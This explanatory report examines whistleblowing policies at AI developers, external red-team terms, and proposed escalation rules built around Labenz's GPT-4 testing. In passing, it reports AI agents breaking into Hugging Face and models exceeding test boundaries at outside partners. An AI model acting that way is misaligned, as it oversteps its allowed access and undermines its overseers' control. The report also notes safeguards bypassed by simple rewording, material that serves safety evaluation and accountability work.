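Kokotajlo helped to organise the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared on 4 June 2024. It asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by holding back vested benefits.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
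3. They would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, signed under his own name. He said he had nothing in particular to warn about, but thought any laboratory trying to build such powerful AI should have to earn the public's trust.

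OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee led by directors and safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. The hotline meets part of the second request by giving people a way to reach the company, but the signatories had also asked for a way to reach regulators and an independent body.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, made the sharpest criticism. He agreed with the spirit of the letter but thought the fourth request would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they saw fit. He called it "arbitrarily broad and underdefined", and said it would have been enough to ask for freedom to discuss risk without revealing confidential material. He also feared for the informal bargain under which employers had always tolerated staff talking publicly about AI causing a catastrophe, as long as nobody leaked.

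Achiam was right that the letter gives few specifics. It doesn't define a "risk-related" concern, name the independent organisation, or include a test for when a process has failed. A frustrated employee could settle all of these in their own favour. The signatories partly anticipated this objection by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists. On that reading, a company could greatly narrow the freedom Achiam disliked by building a good channel. But the letter doesn't specify who would judge whether the channel was good enough, so that would also be disputed.

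Mowshowitz, who sympathised with the signatories, considered the first three requests uncontroversial and the fourth "asking a lot". He suggested there may be cases where a person should break the rule, accept the consequences, and hope for leniency. Some famous disclosures may have come about this way, but this approach does not protect the person who makes one.

### What the companies have published

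OpenAI opened its hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 and published its whistleblowing policy that October. In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, asking the other developers to publish theirs. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, answered with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have still not published theirs.

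| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Full policy | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Google's code of conduct | Code of conduct, harassment policy | None |
| Who may use it | Anyone providing services to OpenAI | Employees, directors and apparently research partners | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners | Employees |
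| Concerns | Misconduct and AI safety | Breaches of the framework | Lawbreaking, safety risks, misleading statements | In development: breaches of its framework, catastrophic danger | Imminent threats to public safety; the rest is unclear |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes | Yes, planned for AI risks | Not public |
| Who handles reports | Compliance team | Responsible Scaling Officer | A reporting team that includes AI experts | Governance staff, the Chief AI Officer, a safety director | Not public |
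| Route to the board | Compliance may refer a report to a committee | None identified | Staff may report to it | None identified | None identified |
| Retaliation | Forbidden, with examples | Forbidden, with examples | Forbidden, with examples | Forbidden, with examples | Forbidden |

The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta rest mostly on what the companies told the Future of Life Institute, so outsiders cannot check them against the policies themselves. xAI said in a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that it keeps its policy private because the policy applies only to its employees. The same is true of most companies' policies, including published ones.

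#### OpenAI's policy and the outside tester

OpenAI's policy applies to employees, agents, interns and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". On its face, this includes unpaid red teamers, whom most American whistleblower laws leave out. OpenAI lists "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes" among its examples of safety concerns. Someone in Nathan Labenz's position could now use the Integrity Line to tell the compliance team that OpenAI seemed to have no plan for controlling its next model. Compliance could pass the report to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so he would not need friends outside the company to put him in touch with a director.

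He would have much less protection for the conversations that led to him losing his place. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or other government bodies, and does not require them to tell the company first. Its policy acknowledges that in Europe the law sometimes protects disclosures to the media or civil society. Elsewhere, OpenAI does not promise protection from retaliation for talking to an academic, a journalist or a private evaluator such as METR, and it may treat such a conversation as misconduct if it reveals confidential information. When OpenAI (2026) announced the revised policy, it said it still distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and cited the technology's implications for US national security. Nine months later, it dismissed three safety researchers and gave this distinction as the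 reason.

OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, including attempts to end someone's employment and subtler treatment, such as a pattern of isolating a person who has raised a concern. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management." This exception is reasonable, since filing a report should not make an employee immune to criticism, but a manager who wants to sideline a critic could easily describe the treatment as feedback or performance management.

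OpenAI's policy sets response deadlines for reports of misconduct, but not for safety concerns. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally to give an update within 30. For complaints about matters such as retaliation or harassment, it may also check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the case closes. AIWI counts these deadlines among the main improvements. Someone who raises a safety concern is promised only that compliance will follow up and say when its review has ended.

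#### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's channel is for people who suspect the company is not following its own safety framework. The company has separate, unpublished policies for other kinds of wrongdoing. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI finds this confusing, since an employee may not know which policy covers a concern before reporting it. AIWI thinks research partners and evaluation organisations can use the channel, but at the time of its assessment it was still trying to establish the extent of their access.

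Anonymous reports at Anthropic go through a system run by the compliance firm NAVEX to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan in December 2025. Reports about that officer go to the company's president. Both recipients are senior executives, and the officer is responsible for the framework that the complaints concern. Someone who believes that the leadership as a whole has abandoned the framework would want to report to somebody more independent of the leadership.

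AIWI credits Anthropic as the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own reporting channel. It also notes that OpenAI published its policy after a scandal, whereas no scandal or regulator forced Anthropic to publish. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other routes, an emergency system for incidents of harmful use and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but neither is much use to someone who is afraid to give their name.

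#### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google's code of conduct gives staff and the extended workforce several ways to report a concern and promises no retaliation. In its survey answers, the company also says that former employees and contractors can use its reporting channel on the same terms as current staff, that the people who run the channel can investigate senior managers without approval, and that it has no contract terms that could deter anyone from disclosing an AI risk. If the internal policy includes all this, Google would lose very little by publishing it.

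Meta told the institute that it was still developing its protocol for AI risks. Reports will go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. At least one of these executives will probably have approved whatever a safety report criticises, and Meta mentions no independent recipient. Very little is known about the policies of xAI, which answered both of the institute's 2025 surveys but not its 2026 survey.

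None of the five companies seems to have accepted the open letter's fourth request in a public document. Google came closest in the survey, where it claimed broad protection for staff who go outside the company when internal channels fail. The survey question gave journalists as an example. Companies have done slightly more to meet the request for a route to an independent body. The institute gave Anthropic and Google full marks for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies, and gave OpenAI and Meta no marks.

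### How much the scores can tell

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn from an international standard for whistleblowing systems (ISO 37002), business guidelines, the EU directive and its own list of AI risks. Its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (July 2025) gave the ISO standard itself 8.4, and no company has come near that score. The second column of scores comes from the November 2025 edition.

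| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Some of this apparent rapid progress may come from companies sharing more information, because the institute gives a company 0 on any point for which it has no information. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not take part in the July 2025 survey, and their scores jumped when they appeared in Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the survey published that November. Meta's score also jumped in 2026, when it answered for the first time. Google's score more than tripled without the company publishing a policy. xAI's score fell between two surveys that it answered, so the institute may also have changed how it scores.

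The order of the top three means very little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, yet OpenAI states in its policy that the Integrity Line lets it exchange messages with reporters who stay anonymous. AIWI listed this as a strength of the 2024 version. The overall score appears to be the average of five category averages. If so, a 10 on that criterion would have raised OpenAI's total to about 5.6, level with Google's and 0.1 points behind Anthropic's.

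The two assessors also disagree about the board. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, and OpenAI had told the institute that staff can report to a director or a board committee. AIWI, which worked from the policy, found no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. The policy's list of contacts doesn't include the board, so an employee reading it wouldn't learn of the option OpenAI described to the institute.

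AIWI compares a company's policy with good practice and discusses the gaps with the company. It made 13 recommendations on OpenAI's 2024 policy and found that the new policy significantly or partly meets eight, including three of the five it considered critical. One of those concerned the legal team's heavy involvement in handling reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had made the same criticism, because the lawyers who received a complaint would also have to defend the company against it. The compliance team now coordinates the process, though AIWI could not tell how independent that team is of the lawyers and executives.

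Some of the remaining gaps in OpenAI's policy would matter most in a lawsuit. OpenAI does not say that its promise against retaliation is legally binding. It also does not rule out using attorney–client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, to withhold records of how it handled a report. A dismissed employee might therefore be unable to see the documents that would show why they were dismissed. The policy also provides no appeal, and AIWI found that it leaves out several things that SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the person who made the report.

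High marks for a policy have not guaranteed a good record. The institute's reviewers thought that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their written policies. However, most of the incidents behind that judgement are not about AI safety, and some are only allegations. In one of the Google cases, a sales employee said she lost her job for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct, but a British employment judge dismissed all three of her claims. DeepSeek, which scored 0 for its policy, has no reported incidents, but this may be only because nobody there has been able to report one.

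### Good for the company, risky for the reporter

A reporting channel can help a company find and fix its problems, and it can protect the people who report them. Research on finding and fixing problems is encouraging, but people often cite it as though it also covered protection.

The largest study of internal channels is a 2020 paper by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They obtained records of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies from NAVEX, which now runs Anthropic's anonymous channel. Companies whose staff used the system more later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in settlements and fines. In a 2018 article about the research, Stubben and Welch estimated that a company whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20% less in settlements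 over three years.

Frequent hotline reports are therefore not a sign of a badly run company, and a lack of reports may be a bad sign. The study cannot fully show that the reports caused the improvement, since a company whose managers listen to staff may both receive more reports and break fewer laws. The study also measures outcomes by the company's legal costs, so a company that fixed every fault and then quietly got rid of everyone who had reported one might do very well on that measure, at least until people stopped reporting.

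The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, regularly asks employees whether they have seen misconduct, whether they reported it, and what happened next. Among Americans who had reported misconduct, 22% said in 2013 that they had suffered retaliation, compared with 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. In a 2008 Australian study of 7,663 public servants at 118 agencies, about 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly.

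Retaliation by American employers is unlikely to have almost quadrupled in seven years. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as retaliation, so one person may include being ignored at lunch while another counts only dismissal. Small changes in the questions or the sample could also change the result considerably. The surveys do suggest that mistreatment is common enough for a careful person to plan for it, but a safety researcher at an AI company can't use them to tell whether her own risk is nearer to one in five or four in five.

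#### Is it safer to go outside?

Three-quarters of the people who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had first raised the matter inside their organisation, according to *Call on AI Companies*, a LessWrong post for AIWI's campaign. AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, particularly where company lawyers handle the reports.

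Together, the figures seem to show that reporting internally first is much riskier than going straight to the SEC. Suppose that 75% of whistleblowers started internally and 25% went straight to the SEC, and that the first group suffered 95% of the retaliation. Those who started internally would then be about 6.3 times as likely to face retaliation, since (0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3.

But the percentages describe different people. The 75% figure covers award winners, whose information led to a successful case, while the 95% figure covers people who suffered retaliation, whether or not they won an award. Being punished for an internal report also gives people a new reason to go to the SEC, which adds them to its files. So the true ratio could be a good deal lower. Part of the difference is probably real, because the SEC accepts confidential tips and an employer can't punish a person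 it doesn't know about.

The advice is also harder to follow in AI than in finance. A trader who sees fraud can report it to a regulator that has investigators and pays rewards. A red teamer who thinks a safeguard is weak often has no comparable agency, and only people inside the company can fix the safeguard before launch. AIWI recommends that AI staff see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern internally, but it does not tell them to avoid internal channels.

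#### What AI company staff think of their channels

No one seems to have published figures on whether staff at AI companies know about or trust their reporting channels. AIWI is running an anonymous survey on this, approved by Coventry University's ethics board and open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what they know about raising concerns, what would stop them, and which channels they would use. The survey was still collecting answers in mid-2026, and no results appear to be public.

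Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI does not intend to rank companies, so the survey may describe the industry without helping someone at a particular firm.

The companies could answer much of this themselves. The Future of Life Institute suggests that a company should publish at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its record of the nine companies mentions no such survey. All nine also scored 0 for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, which would include tracking the share of reports made anonymously, how long investigations take and how many people suffer retaliation for reporting. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish annual whistleblowing statistics. AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, lists no AI developer that reports outcomes, although Anthropic has informally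 shared some information about the use of its channel in a review with METR.

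## How could a safety testing program let people escalate concerns and stay in it?

Outside testers can now report safety concerns to OpenAI's hotline, but their position in a testing programme depends more on its contract and working rules, which a company can rewrite for every new model. Nathan Labenz's attempt to raise a concern about GPT-4 in 2022 went wrong at five points, and a programme could have a rule to address each one.

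| What went wrong in 2022 | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| The staff running the tests would not tell him their plans | Tell testers the conditions for release |
| He knew nobody senior to ask | A written right to escalate, with a named contact outside the team |
| He had no permitted source of advice | A list of advisers whom testers may consult under the NDA |
| A fellow tester reported him | Protection for good-faith peer reports, which someone outside the team assesses |
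| The staff he had criticised removed him | An independent decision, with notice and a chance to reply |

### What outside testers have signed

In 2023 the leading AI companies promised to let outsiders test their models before release. Labenz told 80,000 Hours he hoped this would make testers' position less tenuous than his had been. The terms OpenAI has published since then only partly fulfill that hope.

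When OpenAI invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network that year, it told them about pay and confidentiality, but not how to escalate a concern, whom they could consult or how it would decide to exclude someone. It offered members the chance to discuss general red-teaming practices and findings with one another. It also planned to emphasise new perspectives in later projects, which is sensible, but a member who never hears from OpenAI again can't tell whether it is bringing in new testers or punishing them for raising a concern.

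OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with organisations that test models before release. These treat the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own findings and the contract terms as confidential. Testers must not disclose this information to others and need written approval before publishing. The terms exempt information that is already public and disclosures required by law. Read literally, they would stop a tester from showing an outside expert a worrying result or the clause that makes it secret. The excerpts contain no right to escalate concerns or seek advice, though the full contracts may.

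OpenAI offered some assessors better terms in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and Sam Altman promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published seven principles for assessors, one of which gives it time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four organisations to work inside the company.

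Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with a written escalation route. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions, it can go to executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it can approach the committee directly if that isn't enough. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, while the public version will leave out results from models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team in advance.

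Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

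Apollo's terms also prevent employees from using the assessor as a private channel for warnings. If someone whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

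Anthropic went further by announcing employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

All the 2026 terms apply to organisations. Transluce's staff can ask one another for advice, and people would notice if OpenAI ended a project that both sides had announced. An individual expert who tests a model for ten hours has neither advantage, so individual contracts need the extra rules most.

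### Telling testers the conditions for release

At the start of a project, the company could give each tester a short document listing the conditions the model must meet before release, who decides whether it has met them, and what other testing is under way. One condition might be that the model refuses at least 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests, even after simple rewording. A tester who easily gets past the safeguards of an early version would then know that the company does not intend to release it in that state.

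Testers also need to know what happened to their reports. Labenz had submitted his spear-phishing prompt in the proper format, but he told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI had clearly never turned it into a test that GPT-4 had to pass. A programme could tell testers whether each problem they reported was fixed, postponed or accepted as a risk, and give a one-line reason.

If a list of conditions leaked, rivals could learn how close a launch is. The list could also become evidence against a company that released a model without meeting them, so its lawyers would prefer conditions vague enough to be useless. The company can limit what rivals learn by leaving out dates and technical methods. OpenAI already trusts some outsiders with more than this, since Transluce will see documents from its safety cases. Vagueness is harder to prevent, but a tester who receives a vague condition can at least question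 its wording.

### A right to escalate, and someone to escalate to

The staff running the GPT-4 tests told Labenz, roughly, to do what he had to do. A testing program could define in writing what testers may do. For example, a clause could allow a tester to take a safety concern to a named person outside the team if the team has not answered within ten working days, or immediately if the danger is urgent. Under the clause, doing so would not breach the NDA or be a reason for removal.

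At OpenAI, the contact could work for the Safety and Security Committee. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and it has the authority to delay a release over safety concerns. Reports from testers would give the committee information from people other than the executives whose work it oversees.

Transluce's agreement is the closest existing model, but its escalation route is for disputes over the conditions of Transluce's work. Labenz's dispute was about whether OpenAI could control its next model. A clause for testers should explicitly cover concerns about the company's safety plans. Otherwise, the team running the programme could reply that such concerns are outside its scope, as OpenAI's team did in 2022.

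Directors might fear getting many complaints, some from people with a grudge. If 50 people tested a model, about as many as the Financial Times counted for GPT-4, and one in five escalated a concern, reviewing the ten cases at three hours each would take 30 hours. Part-time directors couldn't do that for every release, so the committee would need its own staff. If those staff reported to the executives, management could decide which complaints the directors saw. Weak complaints would waste some time, but they would stay inside the company and reveal nothing to competitors.

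The committee should decide whether an escalated concern delays a launch. If escalation paused launches automatically, a single mistaken tester could hold up a release for weeks. But without an automatic pause, a company in a hurry could launch before the committee had finished looking into the concern.

The contact also needs a rule for checking what the tester reports. In 2022 the director went to "the team" and came back with a judgement on Labenz. Under a better rule, the contact would ask someone outside the team to try to reproduce the failure, and would send the team's answer to the tester for a reply. If the answer is secret, the contact could at least tell the tester which parts of the concern the answer addressed.

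### Someone to ask for advice

Labenz wanted advice on whether his alarm made sense before he decided what to do about it. Being allowed to write to a committee would not have given him that. Testers without a permitted adviser are likely to ask people they know. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers who have no clear guidance on disclosure and share their findings only with a small group, such as close personal contacts. This description is based on informal discussions with colleagues, not a survey, but it fits what Labenz did.

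A program could instead name about six advisers who have signed the same NDA as the testers. They should include technical experts and a lawyer, and none should work for the company or a rival. Testers could consult any of them without telling the team.

Each adviser is another person who might leak. If each of the six independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6%. If a tester instead confided in four friends who had signed no NDA, each with a 3% chance, it would be about 11%. These numbers are invented, but in this example the list reduces the risk only if testers use it instead of their friends, and they will do that only if they trust the people on it. A company that chose every adviser itself might leave out its critics. Longpre and colleagues warn that this could happen when companies choose which outside bodies approve researchers. An independent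 organisation could therefore nominate half the list.

Security staff might object to involving more outsiders. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside testing partners. That is a good reason not to give advisers access to the model. Most of them would need only a description of what it did. The description could still leak, but sharing it wouldn't risk the model breaking into other systems.

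A written list of approved contacts might help employees too. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak and colleagues described well-defined procedures for working with outside experts as part of "an essential safety mechanism". A list would have answered some of the questions about whom they could talk to, though it would not have settled exactly what they could share.

#### Questions that reveal no secrets

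A tester can sometimes get advice without disclosing anything confidential. Third Opinion, a service for people inside AI companies, lets them anonymously submit a question that leaves out confidential details, then looks for independent experts to answer it.

Labenz could have asked whether it is normal, several months before release, for a model's safeguards to fail when a request is simply reworded. An expert could answer that without knowing which company or model he meant. But he also wanted to know how worrying it was that this model was so capable, and he couldn't ask that without describing it. The service is therefore better for questions about normal practice than questions about an unprecedented result. Even a general question can identify the person asking if only 30 people are testing the model, and a question that leaves out too much can mislead the expert.

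### Who decides on removal

The people who ran the red team decided whether a tester who had criticized them could stay on it. A program could give that decision to someone outside the team who had played no part in the dispute. The tester would receive written notice of the alleged breach, five working days to reply, and a written decision.

Longpre and colleagues propose similar protections for independent researchers who test models already on the market. These researchers need accounts with the companies they study, but the companies' terms of service often forbid the tests. Longpre and colleagues know of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found a plagiarism problem in its image generator.

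One proposal is for companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who do good-faith research and follow its rules for reporting flaws, which usually require keeping the details confidential for about 90 days. Otherwise, a company might sue under American laws against unauthorised computer access or against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would also offer a transparent appeal and restore any account it had penalised by mistake.

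Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company should not be the only judge of who is acting in good faith, a role Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could help with appeals.

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not get the protection just by pretending to be researchers, because it depends on what people do. Someone who publishes a dangerous method before the agreed date has broken the rules and loses the protection. The company's promise also covers only civil lawsuits, so the police could still act.

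Companies have adopted some of this proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope still somewhat ambiguous. In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI writes that it permits and encourages responsible red teaming by good-faith security researchers through its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop still wanted more legal and technical protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. There seems to be no later survey of which companies have adopted the proposal.

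The safe harbour would not have covered Labenz, who was testing an unreleased model by invitation. But a programme like the one he was in could borrow two of its protections, by having an independent party judge whether a tester acted in good faith and by giving testers who were wrongly excluded the right to return.

Five days' notice would be far too long if a tester were sending a training method to a competitor. In that case, the company could suspend access immediately and hear the tester's side afterwards. But a two-week suspension takes up about a quarter of a two-month project, so the decision needs a deadline, and a tester who is cleared should get the lost days back. Even a tester who is not cleared should be able to pursue the original concern until it is answered, since it may still be correct.

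A company could avoid the procedure by waiting for the project to end and never inviting the tester back. It has to be free to choose its testers, but it could record its reasons whenever it doesn't invite back someone who has escalated a concern. The board's committee could check those records for a pattern.

All these rules depend on the company keeping its word. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals in October exposed the risks of self-policing. A tester whose contract contained the rules could sue over a breach, but few people would do that over ten hours' work. Publicity may put more pressure on the company. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Individual testers could likewise have the right to say publicly that they escalated a concern and how long the company took to answer, without revealing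 the concern itself.

### Protecting the tester who reports a colleague

The tester who reported Labenz may have acted in good faith, and a programme that punished such people would learn of real leaks too late. A testing programme could apply the promise against retaliation in OpenAI's current policy to testers who report their peers. It could also copy a rule from the 2024 version that prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously.

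The person who decides on removals would receive the report and separate what the colleague had disclosed from what they had criticised. Labenz would have to answer a claim that he had described GPT-4 to outsiders, but not a claim that he was thinking of going to the board, because the rules would allow that.

Anonymity can protect a malicious reporter as well as an honest one, and it is hard to answer an accuser whose name you don't know. The decision-maker could reduce this problem by telling the accused what the report alleges and by relying on messages and access records, where they exist, instead of the reporter's word. Someone who knowingly files a false report would lose the protection. In a small team, the accused may guess who reported them anyway, so the rule should forbid retaliation by other testers as well as by the company.

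### The 2022 case under these rules

If OpenAI had used all these rules when it tested GPT-4, Labenz would have received a summary of the release conditions and the other safety work under way before he began. By his own account, that would probably have made him slower to go to the board.

If he was still worried about the next model, he could have asked the team and, after ten working days without a proper answer, written to the named contact. The contact would have had someone outside the team try his simple rewordings on the "safety" version.

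He could also have discussed his concern with an adviser from the list. The fellow tester might still have reported him for fear of starting a race, even with an NDA in place. But the rules would have allowed the conversation, so Labenz would probably have stayed in the program. He could then have seen later versions of GPT-4 as OpenAI improved their safeguards, and told the company where those safeguards still failed.

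Even with an official list of advisers, he might have gone to his friends. He told 80,000 Hours that he chose the people he knew who were most likely to have inside information about OpenAI's plans or reasons for him to calm down. An adviser on the list might have known less. If he had described the model to anyone not on the list, OpenAI could still have removed him after hearing his side. It could also have objected to the benchmark questions he tried by hand.

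The rules also could not have guaranteed him a satisfying answer about the next model. OpenAI may not have had a detailed plan in 2022, or the board may have thought the plan adequate and refused to share it. The weakness he found in spear phishing might have lasted just as long, because even if the contact had asked why it was still there, OpenAI could have decided that fixing it was less urgent than other work.
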